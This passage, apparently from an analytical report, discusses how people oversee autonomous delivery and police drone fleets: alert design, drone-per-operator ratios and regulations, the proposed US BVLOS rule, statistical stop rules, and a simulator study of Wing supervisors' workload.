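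Designers should rank alerts by how much the operator can still do, as well as by how serious they are. In Anzen's design, a drone with a critically low battery lands by itself, which is serious but may leave the operator little to do except find out where it landed. An unexpected helicopter two minutes away may deserve attention first, because the operator can still hold launches or bring drones down. Designers should also group alerts that have a common cause. If a phone mast fails and 12 drones lose their links together, 12 flashing borders could hide a thirteenth drone with a different problem.

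During a **handover**, each person may think the other is in control of the drone. Anzen's crews used a call and response in the style of air traffic control, in which the operator told the backup "your control" and the backup answered "my control". The operator should keep control until the backup answers. The backup also needs to know what has gone wrong and which commands the operator has already sent, since a second command could undo the first. The same applies at the end of every shift, when a supervisor may hand over a whole fleet.

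The operator's equipment can also fail. Anzen gave each operator a backup tablet with buttons for five commands: return, brake, avoid, land and open the parachute. Such a backup is useful only if it does not rely on the same internet connection as the main screens.

The **safe default** is what happens if nobody responds. Anzen's drones did not wait for permission to protect themselves. Ljungren and McLaughlin list the automatic responses:

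- if the command link develops a fault, the drone returns to a safe landing zone;
- if satellite navigation develops a fault, it lands, using air pressure to judge its height;
- if the battery is low, it returns, and if the battery is critically low, it lands where it is;
- if it detects another aircraft, it descends to a height that the team chose as lower than crewed aircraft normally fly there but above local obstacles.

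In an emergency landing, the drone also slows enough before the last ten feet to avoid seriously injuring anyone it hits.

These defaults cover problems that a drone can detect. Others are reported to the supervisor, for example in a phone call from the police or a weather warning that nobody has read. For those, the sensible default is to stop launching drones if the supervisor does not acknowledge an alert within a set time. The company would lose some deliveries whenever a supervisor was slow to respond, but new drones would not keep taking off if the supervisor had fainted.

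### The cap and the spare staff

Anzen used a task analysis to arrive at six drones per operator. The team listed every task that the crew and the software do during a flight, normally and in an emergency, and put them on a timeline. It then combined the timelines of several drones and checked whether the crew could still meet every safety deadline, how busy they would be, and what would happen if something unexpected occurred at a bad moment. Ljungren calls the result a theoretical limit, and reports that all crew members then managed six drones safely in simulation and in flight. Unplanned air traffic added to their workload, but the team judged it manageable.

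Suppose each alert takes an operator 20 seconds to handle and must be handled within a minute. The operator can then handle three alerts that arrive together, but not four. Whether one operator can watch six drones or sixty depends on how often four of them need help at once. That may almost never happen if faults are unrelated, but a storm or a network failure may cause it every time. A cap on drones per operator that assumes unrelated faults could therefore be far too high.

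The figure of six applies to Asylon's security patrols with the automation they had at the time, when the software could fly the mission but the operator had to be ready to take over. Ljungren and McLaughlin expect higher ratios to be possible if the drones can also detect aircraft that do not broadcast, avoid people and unmapped obstacles, and coordinate with other traffic. Their list is a useful check on any company that wants to raise its ratio, although both are executives in the drone industry and would gain from higher ratios. The cap should also come down if a software update makes false alarms more common, and stay down until the company has fixed the problem.

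Software can enforce the cap by holding the next launch until another drone has landed, which is more reliable than asking a supervisor to refuse work during the dinner rush. The simulator Adams and colleagues used had a similar setting, which regulated how many drones one pilot could have in the air.

A company that caps the number of drones per supervisor still needs spare capacity for busy periods and absences. If it has 22 drones in the air on average but 44 at dinner time, a cap of 16 means it needs three supervisors at the peak, with room for only four more drones between them. If one supervisor became ill, the other two would be 12 drones over their combined limit of 32. The company would need a fourth person ready to step in, or it would have to stop launching.

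Stopping launches is the easiest way for a delivery operator to reduce a supervisor's load. If ten-minute flights are evenly spread and the operator launches no more, about half the drones will land within five minutes, and none has to be transferred to someone else. This doesn't help in an emergency that must be handled within 30 seconds. Police departments can't rely on it either, because a large incident may require more drones just when pilots are busiest.

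### Approved ratios and flown ratios

Companies and regulators quote several different figures for drones per operator as if they were the same. The number that the software can control is usually the highest and the least informative. Manna, an Irish delivery company, has said its system can handle 20 drones per operator, and the Australian company Swoop Aero has said its own can handle 30, but PwC Consulting found that Manna was flying three and Swoop Aero had approval for five. Regulators set the approved ratio as a limit, and a supervisor may rarely reach it. The flown ratio changes from minute to minute, and its average and peak would be the most useful figures.

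US operators have two main ways around the rule of one drone per pilot (14 CFR 107.35). Police and inspection operators can get a waiver. Waivers can't cover paid delivery of other people's goods beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so companies such as Wing use exemptions under the rules for air carriers. Under these exemptions, pilots must train for the highest drone-to-pilot ratio they will work at, in an FAA-approved programme, and the FAA tests any operator that wants to increase its ratio. Operators will depend on these waivers and exemptions until the FAA issues the new BVLOS rule.

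The waivers have become easier to get. Player and Stoltz report that in September 2025 Las Vegas police received the first approval for one pilot to oversee up to four Skydio drones. The New York Power Authority followed in January 2026. The FAA then created a streamlined process for public safety agencies, and 12 more agencies had approval by May 2026, including the police in New York City and San Francisco. These approvals build on existing ones for flying low, typically up to 200 feet above the ground or within 50 feet of a structure, where few crewed aircraft operate.

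| Operator | Ratio | What the figure represents | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas Metropolitan Police | 1:4 | Approved | September 2025 | Player and Stoltz |
| New York Power Authority | 1:4 | Approved | January 2026 | Player and Stoltz |
| 12 more US police and sheriff's departments | 1:4 | Approved | By May 2026 | Player and Stoltz |
| Asylon, Griffiss airport | 1:6 | Flown in tests | 2023 | Ljungren |
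| Wing, US | 1:16 | Approved maximum | September 2024 | PwC Consulting |
| Zipline, US | 1:6 | Flown, as a maximum | December 2023 | PwC Consulting |
| Amazon Prime Air, US | 1:4 | Flown | February 2025 | PwC Consulting |
| Manna, Ireland | 1:3 | Flown, with 1:4 planned | November 2024 | PwC Consulting |
| Swoop Aero, Australia | 1:5 | Approved | December 2023 | PwC Consulting |

The delivery figures are about two to three years old, and companies may have changed their ratios since. PwC Consulting's overview gives Manna's ratio as 1:4, but its detailed account puts it at 1:3, with 1:4 planned. The detailed account is more believable because it draws on a conversation with the company. UPS Flight Forward, Causey Aviation and DroneUp had not moved to monitored autonomy and were still at 1:1. Manna was also at 1:1 in Texas, although it flew several drones per operator in Ireland.

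In Europe, approval for one person to supervise several drones depends on the country. Operators usually have to assess their risks with the SORA method, which considers one drone at a time and has no settled way to assess a shared supervisor. Operators told PwC Consulting that Ireland had still used it to approve multi-drone flights, while Germany had not. An operator in Ireland that wants to add drones has to pass a test and show how one person will keep the risk down. This is a sensible way to fill the gap in SORA, but a regulator in one country may give little weight to the number of drones per supervisor approved in another.

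The UK was further behind. The Civil Aviation Authority's 2024 plan for routine BVLOS flights covered one pilot flying one drone, and left flying several drones per pilot for later. PwC Consulting inferred from the plan that this might be allowed around 2028. Canada already let one pilot fly up to five drones within sight without a special certificate if the control station was designed for it, but required the certificate for any BVLOS flight.

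As of March 2025, Japan had no specific rules for flying several drones at once, and there was no known case of anyone doing it there over people without special control of the area below. To help change that, the government-backed ReAMo project has worked on ways to show that one-to-many flights are safe. It also commissioned the survey of foreign practice from PwC Consulting to help Japanese operators prepare their applications. The survey recommends that Japan set criteria for judging multi-drone operations and specify the training that supervisors need. It also warns that Wing's system could not be used in Japan unchanged, because it relies on ADS-B to avoid crewed aircraft. A Japanese operator would need another method, and the researchers did not know of a suitable one.

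## Strategic oversight: people set the limits and the system runs the flights

A supervisor at Wing can pause launches or make drones land, but the drones often react to trouble before she does. Supporters of strategic oversight conclude that no supervisor is needed, because watching individual flights adds little to safety. In their view, a delivery flight is safe because engineers tested the drone, the company set limits in advance on where and in what weather it may fly, and a fault found in one drone is corrected in all of them.

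One argument for this approach is that it applies limits consistently. A pilot who is behind on dinner orders may decide that the wind is still acceptable, while a pilot across town decides that it isn't. A wind limit in software is the same at every launch site and at every hour. Corrections also spread faster, because when engineers fix the landing software, every drone gets the fix in the next update, whereas a pilot who learns something from a close call may not pass it on.

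The best argument for strategic oversight is that somebody who counts unplanned landings across the whole fleet has a much better chance of noticing a rise in their rate than a supervisor who sees only some of the flights. Suppose one flight in 1,000 ends in an unplanned landing, or two a day in the illustrative service of 2,000 flights a day. With two supervisors on duty and two shifts a day, each supervisor sees about one such landing every two shifts. If a bad batch of motors doubles the rate, each sees about one per shift and could easily attribute the change to bad luck.

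Removing supervisors saves less than their wages, because the company then depends more heavily on people who analyse the data, test updates and audit flights. In the illustrative service, supervision costs between $0.45 and $1.35 a flight, while four of these analysts, at $60 an hour for eight hours a day, would cost $0.96 a flight. At 30,000 flights a day, Wing's planned maximum in Houston, the same four would cost about $0.06 a flight. Strategic oversight therefore suits large fleets, and a small company may be tempted to drop the supervisors without hiring the analysts.

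### Limits that software enforces

The first limit people set is the area where the drones may fly. Under the US proposal, a company would need the regulator's approval for that area. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the company would identify the boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights, and the places for takeoff, landing and loading. It would also have to ensure that the command link covers the area and have a procedure for losing the link. People can do this work well because they have weeks instead of seconds. They can drive around the area, find a dead spot behind a hospital and mark the fields where a drone could come down. The company has to repeat the survey because an empty lot that was a good emergency landing place in March may be a building site by June.

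A company bases its weather limits on tests. Suppose they show that a drone can hold its position in gusts of up to 30 miles per hour. A launch limit of 30 would be too high, because the wind can rise during the flight and the nearest gauge may be miles from the drone. The company might choose 22 instead, and resume launches only after gusts have stayed below 18 for 15 minutes, so that the service doesn't stop and restart with every lull. The person who sets the limit should not also be responsible for meeting the delivery target, because a cautious limit reduces deliveries every windy day, while the harm from a lax one may not appear for months.

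The system enforces these limits by refusing to launch the drone if any check fails. An out-of-date reading should count as a failed check, because a weather station that stopped transmitting an hour ago may still show calm conditions after the wind has picked up. The company should also restrict who can override a limit, because one that any technician can override won't reliably keep drones on the ground. It might allow overrides for urgent deliveries of medicine, but it should record and count them. If overrides become frequent, either the limit is wrong or the staff have stopped taking it seriously.

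Once the drone is in the air, conformance monitoring compares the flight with its plan. The proposed US rule calls this plan an operational intent, according to Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots. It describes a flight as one or more volumes of airspace with start and end times. In monitored autonomy, an alert goes to the supervisor. In strategic oversight, software has to respond, for example by steering the drone back into its volume or, if that fails, by ending the flight. People later see a weekly count of the alerts.

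How useful that count is depends on the size of the volumes. A wide corridor produces few alerts, but a drone could drift over a school without triggering one. A very narrow corridor would produce an alert at every gust. According to Pilot Institute, the proposal also includes a measure of how well an operator follows its plans over a period. An average like this can show that a fleet is getting worse, but it can also hide one drone that strays badly among a thousand that stay on course.

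### Approving and releasing software changes

Correcting a whole fleet at once is attractive because it is fast, but that speed is also dangerous because a bad update can put the same fault in every drone overnight. Before an update is approved, somebody other than its programmer should review the changes and run recorded flights through the new version, including flights that ended badly. Test drones can then fly with the new version in areas away from people.

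Test flights alone provide limited evidence that a drone design is safe. The news site DroneXL (2025) reports that the proposed US rule would require 150 hours of test flying for a design, or 900 ten-minute flights, without a failure that leads to unsafe conditions. If all of them go well, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about one in 300 flights. At that rate, the illustrative service would have more than six unsafe failures a day. Engineers therefore also need evidence from the design itself, such as backup motors and tests of each part. DroneXL reports that the proposal would require redundancy in propulsion and power.

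A staged release gives the update to a few drones first. If 5 percent of the 2,000 daily flights use the new version, it will make 1,000 flights in ten days. At the usual rate, the company would expect one unplanned landing in those flights. If the update doubled the rate, the company would expect two, which nobody could tell apart from chance. If the update made the rate ten times higher, the company would expect ten, which would be a clear warning while most of the fleet still had the old version.

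The first drones to receive the update should also fly in varied conditions, because ten days in a calm suburb would not show how the new version handles gusts between tall buildings. The company must be able to return to the old version quickly, which may be difficult if the update also changed the maps or battery settings.

A smaller deterioration will show only after the wider release. Wing updates its planning software monthly. A company that did the same and tested each version in a ten-day trial would then have about 20 days to judge it across the fleet before the next version arrived.

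### A stop rule with numbers

A stop rule is a threshold, set in advance, at which the company suspends launches until it has found the cause. Drones already in the air would normally finish their flights, since landing 22 of them at once in a town would itself be dangerous.

The illustrative service makes 14,000 flights a week, so at the usual rate of one in 1,000 it expects 14 unplanned landings. Suppose it stops launches at the twenty-fourth landing in any calendar week. If the landings are independent of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count when rare events happen at a steady average rate. The chance that the count N reaches 24 is

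P(N ≥ 24) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to 23,

where λ is the average number of landings a week. With λ = 14, the chance is 0.9 percent, so the company would stop needlessly about once every two years. If the fault rate doubles, λ becomes 28 and the chance rises to 80 percent. **It therefore takes 14,000 flights to have a four-in-five chance of noticing that the fault rate has doubled.** After 28,000 flights, or two full weeks, the chance is 96 percent.

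By the time the twenty-fourth landing triggers the rule, the town will have had about a dozen more unplanned landings than usual. The company could lower the threshold to 21, which would raise the chance of noticing in the first week to 93 percent. But it would also stop needlessly about every five months, and managers who have experienced a few false alarms may look for ways around the rule.

Larger changes show up sooner. If the rate rises tenfold, the twenty-fourth landing comes after about 2,400 flights, or a little over a day. A second rule that stops launches at the eighth landing in one day would catch the increase after about 800 flights, but it would also add a needless stop about every two and a half years.

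The company needs about the same number of faults to detect a doubling in a fault's rate, however rare the fault is, so detecting a doubling takes ten times as many flights for a fault that is ten times rarer.

| Usual fault rate | Flights for an 80 percent chance of noticing a doubling | At 2,000 flights a day | At 30,000 flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 14,000 | 7 days | Half a day |
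| 1 in 10,000 | 140,000 | 70 days | 5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 million | Nearly 2 years | 47 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 14 million | 19 years | 15 months |

A company can't wait for 24 injuries, so its threshold for serious events has to be one: a drone hits somebody, a parachute fails to open, or a drone leaves its approved area for unknown reasons. For early warning, the company also has to count smaller, more frequent events that tend to come before accidents, such as hard landings or drones returning with too little battery. This works only if those events are connected to the accidents. The number of hard landings, for example, is a poor measure of the risk of hitting a crane.

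The sums also assume that faults are independent, which is not true when a storm brings down eight drones in ten minutes. To avoid mistaking bad weather for faulty motors, the company could count the storm as one event in the weekly total and have a separate rule for several landings close together.

### Incident reviews and flight audits

After an unplanned landing, the reviewers ask which limit or test should have prevented it and which other drones have the same weakness. Suppose a drone loses a motor and the review finds water in a connector. The company can ground every drone with that connector whenever it rains, until it has replaced the part. Only reminding one technician to look more carefully would leave the rest of the fleet with the same weakness.

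Under the US proposal, companies would also report events to the regulator. The FAA's list includes unplanned or precautionary landings, loss of control or communication, malfunctions that lead to flights into unauthorised areas, and property damage of more than $500. Companies would report each drone's flight hours too, so the agency could calculate fault rates and combine figures from companies that fly the same model. Combined data from five companies the size of the illustrative service could reveal a doubling in the fault rate in a day and a half. However, according to Pilot Institute, companies would have ten days to report an event and would submit flight data monthly. A company could make 20,000 flights in those ten days, so it can't rely on the regulator to stop its drones.

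Incident reviews cover only the problems that people or sensors detected. To find the others, auditors closely examine a random sample of flights in which nothing seems to have gone wrong. If they audit 300 flights and find no hidden problem, they can be 95 percent confident that such problems affect fewer than one flight in 100. To establish a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, they need about 3,000 flights with no hidden problem, which takes five months at 20 audits a day.

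An audit that uses only the drone's own log can miss a faulty sensor, such as the unshielded barometer that Audronis and Abramovitz found, because a log full of wrong altitudes can look normal. Auditors need something independent to compare it with, such as video from the drop point, radar or a second tracker on the drone. Complaints from residents are useful too. If a neighbour reports a drone at rooftop height and the log shows 200 feet, the auditors should find out which is wrong.

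### The proposed US rule

The FAA (2025) proposed rules for this kind of flying on 7 August 2025 (90 FR 38212). The main rules, in a new Part 108 of the federal aviation regulations, would cover routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). A new Part 146 would cover the data services that support them.

*Beyond Line of Sight* (2026), by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the proposed rule to a committee that the FAA convened in 2021. The committee made 70 recommendations, and its members included Wing and Amazon Prime Air. Companies that would benefit from the rule therefore helped shape it, but they also had more experience with such flights than almost anyone else.

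The proposal is not yet law. The first comment period closed on 6 October 2025. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments until 11 February, but only on right of way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. More than half of the first-round comments had dealt with right of way. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has been reviewing the final rule since 10 July 2026. Congress set the 7 December deadline by giving the FAA 16 months from the proposal, as AVweb explains. The agency had missed the September 2024 deadline for the proposal itself. The reopened topics are the most likely to change, but the FAA can also revise the provisions on staff and automation.

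Companies would need either a permit or a certificate. A permit, meant for smaller operations, would allow a package delivery company up to 100 active drones of no more than 55 pounds each, according to DroneXL. A certificate would raise the weight limit to 110 pounds and remove the cap on the fleet, but it would require a more thorough review by the FAA. A company would also need a certificate to fly over areas in the two densest of the proposal's five population categories. Wing's 75 Houston sites could hold up to 1,800 drones, and a permit would cover only about four full sites.

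Certificate holders would also need a safety management system, an organised way for a company to find and control its risks. Pilot Institute lists its parts as a written safety policy, a process for identifying and reducing risks, checks that the process works, and efforts to promote safety among the staff. Stop rules, incident reviews and audits would fit into such a system, but a company could presumably meet the requirement with weaker versions of them. Permit holders would not need a safety management system, but 100 delivery drones can make thousands of flights a day, and a company that relies on strategic oversight needs stop rules, incident reviews and audits whatever its size.

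The proposed rule would require an operations supervisor for every operation except recreational flying. The FAA's explanation of the rule, quoted by DroneXL, describes this person as the "final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft". The company would judge whether the person has suitable training, experience or expertise. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a lawyer's summary of the proposal, adds that the supervisor is responsible for making sure staff are adequately trained. The supervisor need not watch any drones, and the role is closer to that of a chief of operations.

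The flight coordinator oversees flights directly and intervenes if necessary. In monitored autonomy, the supervisor has this role. A coordinator would not need a pilot certificate, but would need five hours of experience with the model of drone within the past 12 months. Five hours is about 30 ten-minute flights. If one flight in 1,000 ends in an unplanned landing, a trainee who follows one drone at a time has only a 3 percent chance of seeing one in those five hours, so most trainees would need simulator training to experience one.

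The coordinator would have few ways to steer a drone. The proposal requires what the FAA calls simplified user interaction, which excludes designs that depend on a stick, pedals or throttle. The coordinator could still use buttons, knobs or touchscreens to give simple commands, such as a new heading, speed or altitude, which is more control than Wing's supervisors have now. One speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update* reads the proposal as banning all manual control, which would disqualify many existing drones. Critics question whether people should lose manual control as a fallback.

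Under the proposed Part 146, the FAA would approve and regulate automated data service providers, companies whose networked software supports or manages flights. They might compare different operators' plans, monitor conformance or supply the positions of other aircraft. A drone operator could provide these services for itself or buy them from another company. Pilot Institute describes three levels of service. The first two support Part 108 flights, and only the second relies on what the proposal calls regulatory relief. The third is for other kinds of operation.

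Shared services would help companies avoid each other's drones, but they could also create common-cause events. If a provider releases a faulty update, several fleets may plan bad routes at once, even though no operator has changed anything. Providers would have to record their software revisions, and operators would have to report a failed service to the FAA. Both duties would help investigators afterwards, but to limit the damage at the time, providers would need staged releases as much as the fleets do.

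### When a flight coordinator would be required

Accounts of the proposal disagree about whether somebody must always watch the flights. Under a heading about certified operators, the FAA's fact sheet lists the operations supervisor and the flight coordinator as positions the agency proposes to require. DRONELIFE also reports that certified operators must designate both. According to CSIS, operators would have to employ coordinators to monitor individual flights.

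DroneXL gives a narrower condition, under which a coordinator is necessary only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require one. If the manufacturer decided its drone needed no coordinator, and the FAA agreed, the drone could fly with nobody monitoring it. Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* is consistent with this, because it lists an operations supervisor for each operation and flight coordinators "where needed".

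DroneXL's version is probably more accurate, because it names the document that would settle the question, while the FAA's fact sheet is a short list of highlights that may omit the condition. The final rule should state the condition plainly, because a Part 108 flight with a coordinator would be under monitored autonomy, while one without would be under strategic oversight. In the second case, the manufacturer would have made that choice, through its manual, for every town where the drone flies.

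Several limits would also apply to how many drones one coordinator may oversee. The manufacturer's instructions would state a ratio of drones to coordinators, a requirement that Pilot Institute places in section 108.720. Under section 108.210(b), as Nilsson summarises it, a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage, in normal conditions or in emergencies. The FAA would also evaluate proposals to fly several drones case by case. In practice the lowest number should apply, so if the manual allows 20 drones, the company's tests show a coordinator can handle 12 in a storm, and the FAA approves 10, the limit is 10.

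Manufacturers would have a commercial reason to write instructions that don't require a coordinator, because a drone that needs none is cheaper to operate. The FAA's acceptance of the design is the main check on this. A sensible manufacturer would also vary the requirement by operation. The same drone might need no coordinator on a fixed route between two hospitals, but need one for deliveries to gardens it has never flown to.

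### Hazards that nobody wrote down

The main objection to strategic oversight is that limits set in advance don't cover situations nobody foresaw. Suppose a film crew raises a balloon on a steel cable beside a delivery route and tells nobody. The planner has no record of the cable, so it keeps sending drones past it. Conformance monitoring shows every drone on its plan, the automatic checks pass, and no fault count rises until a drone hits the cable. The danger goes undetected because most of these tools look for drones that depart from the plan, not for errors in the plan itself. Because the software uses the same map for every flight, it will send another drone past the cable every few minutes.

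Regulators can also set poor limits. CSIS objects to the proposal's use of population density to help decide where drones must detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, because low-flying aircraft can be common over thinly populated land. Daleo reports in Flying that groups representing pilots also fear the proposal would increase the risk to crewed aircraft. If the regulator has misjudged where aircraft fly, thousands of drones could follow the rules and still risk colliding with them.

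Supporters of strategic oversight can reply that the other models would often miss the same hazard. A supervisor who follows dots on a screen can't see a cable, and a person who reviews each flight may be using the same map as the planner. Designers also don't have to foresee every specific hazard, since a camera that detects obstacles could find the cable even if nobody had thought of balloons. CSIS recommends several independent layers of protection against collisions in the air, so that one can work when another fails, and the same reasoning applies to obstacles. Once a drone has encountered the hazard, the company can add a new limit for the whole fleet within the hour.

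The reply is convincing about supervisors who would have seen nothing, but it leaves out people on the ground. A police officer or a resident may notice the cable straight away and need somebody to call. A company that uses strategic oversight should therefore still have someone on duty to answer the phone and pause flights over part of the town, though that person would not have to watch the drones. A quick correction also would not protect anyone under the first drone, which is a good reason to begin with few flights in each new town.

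Poor limits may last longer if nobody outside the company examines them. CSIS doubts whether the FAA can police so many new operators, and warns that routine BVLOS flights without enough inspectors, maintenance standards or enforcement powers could undermine public confidence. Outside scrutiny matters more for strategic oversight than for the other two models because the limits are the main protection. In the other models, a reviewer or supervisor may catch an individual flight that a bad limit allows.

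Before removing the supervisors, a company could test the claim that watching adds little by checking, for each intervention, whether the software would have handled the problem safely without it. If supervisors made no useful intervention in 100,000 flights, the company could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below three per 100,000. At 2,000 flights a day, that could still mean up to 22 useful interventions a year, and the company would have to decide whether any of them might have prevented an injury. The test would not detect hazards that both the software and the supervisors missed, and the company would have to repeat it in a town with different weather, buildings and air traffic.

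## How many drones one person can supervise

A company that keeps its supervisors has to decide how many drones each one will oversee. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required level of performance.

### The fan-out estimate

The classic estimate of fan-out uses two times. Neglect time is how long a person can safely leave a drone alone, and interaction time is how long she spends on it when it needs her:

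fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can operate for ten minutes without attention and each interaction takes 30 seconds, one person can supervise 21 drones. Attending to the other 20 takes ten minutes, so the supervisor returns to the first just as it needs her again. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of this calculation that uses a drone's activity time instead of its neglect time. It gives the same answer if activity time includes the interaction, since ten and a half minutes divided by 30 seconds is also 21.

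The formula assumes that the drones need help in perfect rotation. In practice they need it at irregular times, so some wait while the supervisor deals with others. A common correction adds the average wait to the interaction time. If drones wait 30 seconds on average, each 30-second interaction counts as a minute, and the fan-out falls from 21 to 11. This estimate is cautious because waiting delays the drone without adding to the supervisor's work.

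Drones also wait longer for the supervisor as the fleet grows. Suppose the ten minutes and the 30 seconds are averages, and both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, as is usually assumed for such queues. With 11 drones, the supervisor is busy about half of the time and a drone waits 23 seconds on average. With 21, she is busy 87 percent of the time and the average wait is 95 seconds. A drone hovering over an empty car park with a full battery may be able to wait that long, but one with a helicopter approaching cannot.

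Fan-out works best for robots that regularly need new instructions. A delivery drone may need none for weeks. If it needs three minutes of help once in 100 flight hours, the formula gives a fan-out of 2,001. That figure shows only that one supervisor would have enough time to help all the drones if no two needed help at once. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) argue that there is no universal limit, because the number of robots one person can supervise varies widely with the task, the controls and how the robots behave. To find the limit for a particular service, researchers have to test people doing that job.

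### Six supervisors and a simulated fleet

The closest test of parcel delivery is the simulator study that Adams and colleagues ran with Wing. Seven of the company's trained supervisors took part, but the researchers excluded one because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six were men aged 28 to 45, with between one month and four and a half years of experience in the job.

Each supervisor oversaw simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth for an hour, took a break of at least an hour and a half, and then did a second hour with a larger fleet. In the first session, three supervisors had drones from 10 nests, averaging 27 in the air, and the other three had drones from 24 nests, averaging 31. In the second session, all six had drones from 24 nests and an average of 76 drones, nearly five times the 16 that Wing's approval allowed in 2024. The larger fleet varied more than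 the researchers intended, averaging 90 drones in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, and they could not find out why.

Every session had six ten-minute periods in the same order. Three quiet periods alternated with three eventful ones: one crewed aircraft coming near the drones, then two, then bad weather. The supervisors were to pause launches if a crewed aircraft was below a certain altitude and either inside the inner circle on their map or heading for it. The researchers designed the aircraft encounters not to require a pause, but the bad weather did require one, because of high winds in the first session and low cloud in the second.

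The supervisors wore a chest strap, an eye tracker, a microphone and armbands that recorded muscle activity. An algorithm turned the readings into a workload score between 0 and 100, where 60 or more counts as overload and less than 20 means the person has too little to do. The average score was 29 for all three fleets, which had 27, 31 and 76 drones. The score sometimes dipped below 20 but never came near 60. The supervisors' own ratings, converted to a similar scale, averaged 24 and 21 for the two smaller fleets and 18 for the large one.

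The eye-tracking data help to explain why the extra drones made so little difference. The supervisors spent 71 percent of their time looking at the displays on the map of crewed aircraft and 24 percent on Wing's own drones. More than doubling the number of drones did not increase the number of aeroplanes and helicopters, which were mainly what the supervisors watched. At least for air traffic, this supports Wing's claim that a supervisor's workload depends more on the area than on the number of drones.

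In each period, the researchers also asked the supervisors three questions to test their awareness of the situation: which aircraft was behaving most erratically, whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes, and whether they expected its operation to change in the next two. The supervisors got 93 percent of the answers right with the smaller fleets and 96 percent with the large one.

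These scores are less impressive than they look because most of the questions were easy. The correct answer to both questions about the next few minutes was "no" throughout the quiet periods and the aircraft encounters. When no crewed aircraft posed a threat, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the map as the most erratic one. A supervisor who named an aircraft at random, always answered "no" and never touched the controls would have got at least 14 of the 18 answers right, or 78 percent.

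Bad weather was a harder test because a supervisor had to notice the new report and pause launches before "no" became the right answer. The percentages correspond to 12 wrong answers out of 216 in the whole study, nine of them in the weather periods. In the first session, seven of the 12 answers that depended on noticing the weather were wrong. Four of the six supervisors had apparently not paused launches more than two minutes after the report changed, and three still had not after more than five minutes.

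The change was easy to miss because the weather report was a line of aviation code in the corner of a monitor. In the first session, the important difference was one digit, when the wind speed rose from 12 knots to 22. Wing's supervisors normally have live weather tools, so they might have reacted faster at their own desks. They did much better in the second session, with two wrong answers out of 12, probably because they had learned what to expect.

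### The model that predicted overload

Adams and colleagues compared the measured workload with predictions from IMPRINT Pro, a program that simulates people at work. They set the number of drones in the model to the averages from the trials. By default, the program adds the same amount of workload for every drone, so 90 drones are 90 times as much work as one. The researchers thought this was wrong for drones that fly themselves, because a person scanning a screen full of them does not study each in turn. They replaced the straight line with a logarithmic curve:

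w = a + b ln n

Here w is the workload, n is the number of drones and ln is the natural logarithm. The workload of supervising one drone is a, because ln 1 is zero, and b sets how quickly the workload grows as the fleet gets larger. Taking a outside the brackets and writing r for b/a gives the form that the researchers used:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Because r is a proportion, researchers can estimate it from measures other than workload, such as how much longer people take to find an object on a screen as the number of objects increases. The team set r at 0.5 based on earlier work with robot swarms and computer models.

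| Drones | Workload with r = 0.5, as a multiple of one drone's | Workload if every drone adds the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 10 |
| 30 | 2.70 | 30 |
| 90 | 3.25 | 90 |
| 300 | 3.85 | 300 |

Going from 30 drones to 90 raises the workload by about 20 percent, from 2.70 to 3.25. If workload rose in proportion to the number of drones, it would triple.

Even with this gentler curve, the model predicted overload in every condition. Its average prediction was 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the large one, while the measured averages were all about 29. For the period with two crewed aircraft and the large fleet, it predicted 119, although measured scores could not exceed 100. The researchers attribute the overestimates to the limits of the program and the lack of good models for this kind of work. They also note that the model treated two approaching aircraft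 as two separate jobs, although a supervisor can often watch both at once.

The model was wrong about the growth in workload as well as its level. It predicted that workload would rise 18 percent between 29 and 76 drones, but the measured rise was less than 1 percent. To match that, r would have to be about 0.01 instead of 0.5. However, the supervisors had more practice by the second session, which may have hidden some of the growth.

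A logarithmic curve is also a poor basis for a limit on the number of drones. Suppose a supervisor can cope with three times the workload of one drone. She reaches that point at about 55 drones if r is 0.5, but at about 148 if r is 0.4. Nobody knows r precisely enough for a regulator to choose between those limits. The curve also describes only the effort of scanning a screen, and leaves out motor failures and other faults, which increase in proportion to the fleet.

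### Does the study debunk the older theory?

Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that supervising more drones makes a pilot perform worse. They trace the theory to work on ground robots in the early 2010s, when robots needed more help than Wing's drones do. If the theory is that more drones always mean worse performance, one good counterexample would refute it, and this study may be one. The study is much weaker evidence that one person can safely supervise 76 drones over a town.

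One weakness of the study is that the large fleet always came second. The supervisors said they found the start of the first session harder because they did not know what to expect. In that session, the average workload score of those with 24 nests fell from 34 in the first quiet period to 25 in the third. Practice could therefore have hidden an increase in workload from the larger fleet. If 45 extra drones raised the score by five points and an hour's experience lowered it by five, the averages would look much as they did. Giving half of the supervisors the large fleet first would have separated the two effects without requiring more sessions.

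The study also tested only six people. The researchers calculated an 89 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which is reasonable for a difference in average workload, but safety depends more on unusual cases. If none of six supervisors becomes overloaded, the true overload rate among supervisors could still be as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The study found a small increase in workload with the larger fleet towards the end of the period with two crewed aircraft, although scores stayed far below overload.

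The trials also left out the events that should become more common as a fleet grows. The researchers excluded the command to land immediately because supervisors rarely use it and because the trials were meant to focus on monitoring and the first response. None of the six periods focused on a faulty drone. A supervisor who has just ordered an emergency landing has to concentrate on that drone and the street below it, however many others are in the air.

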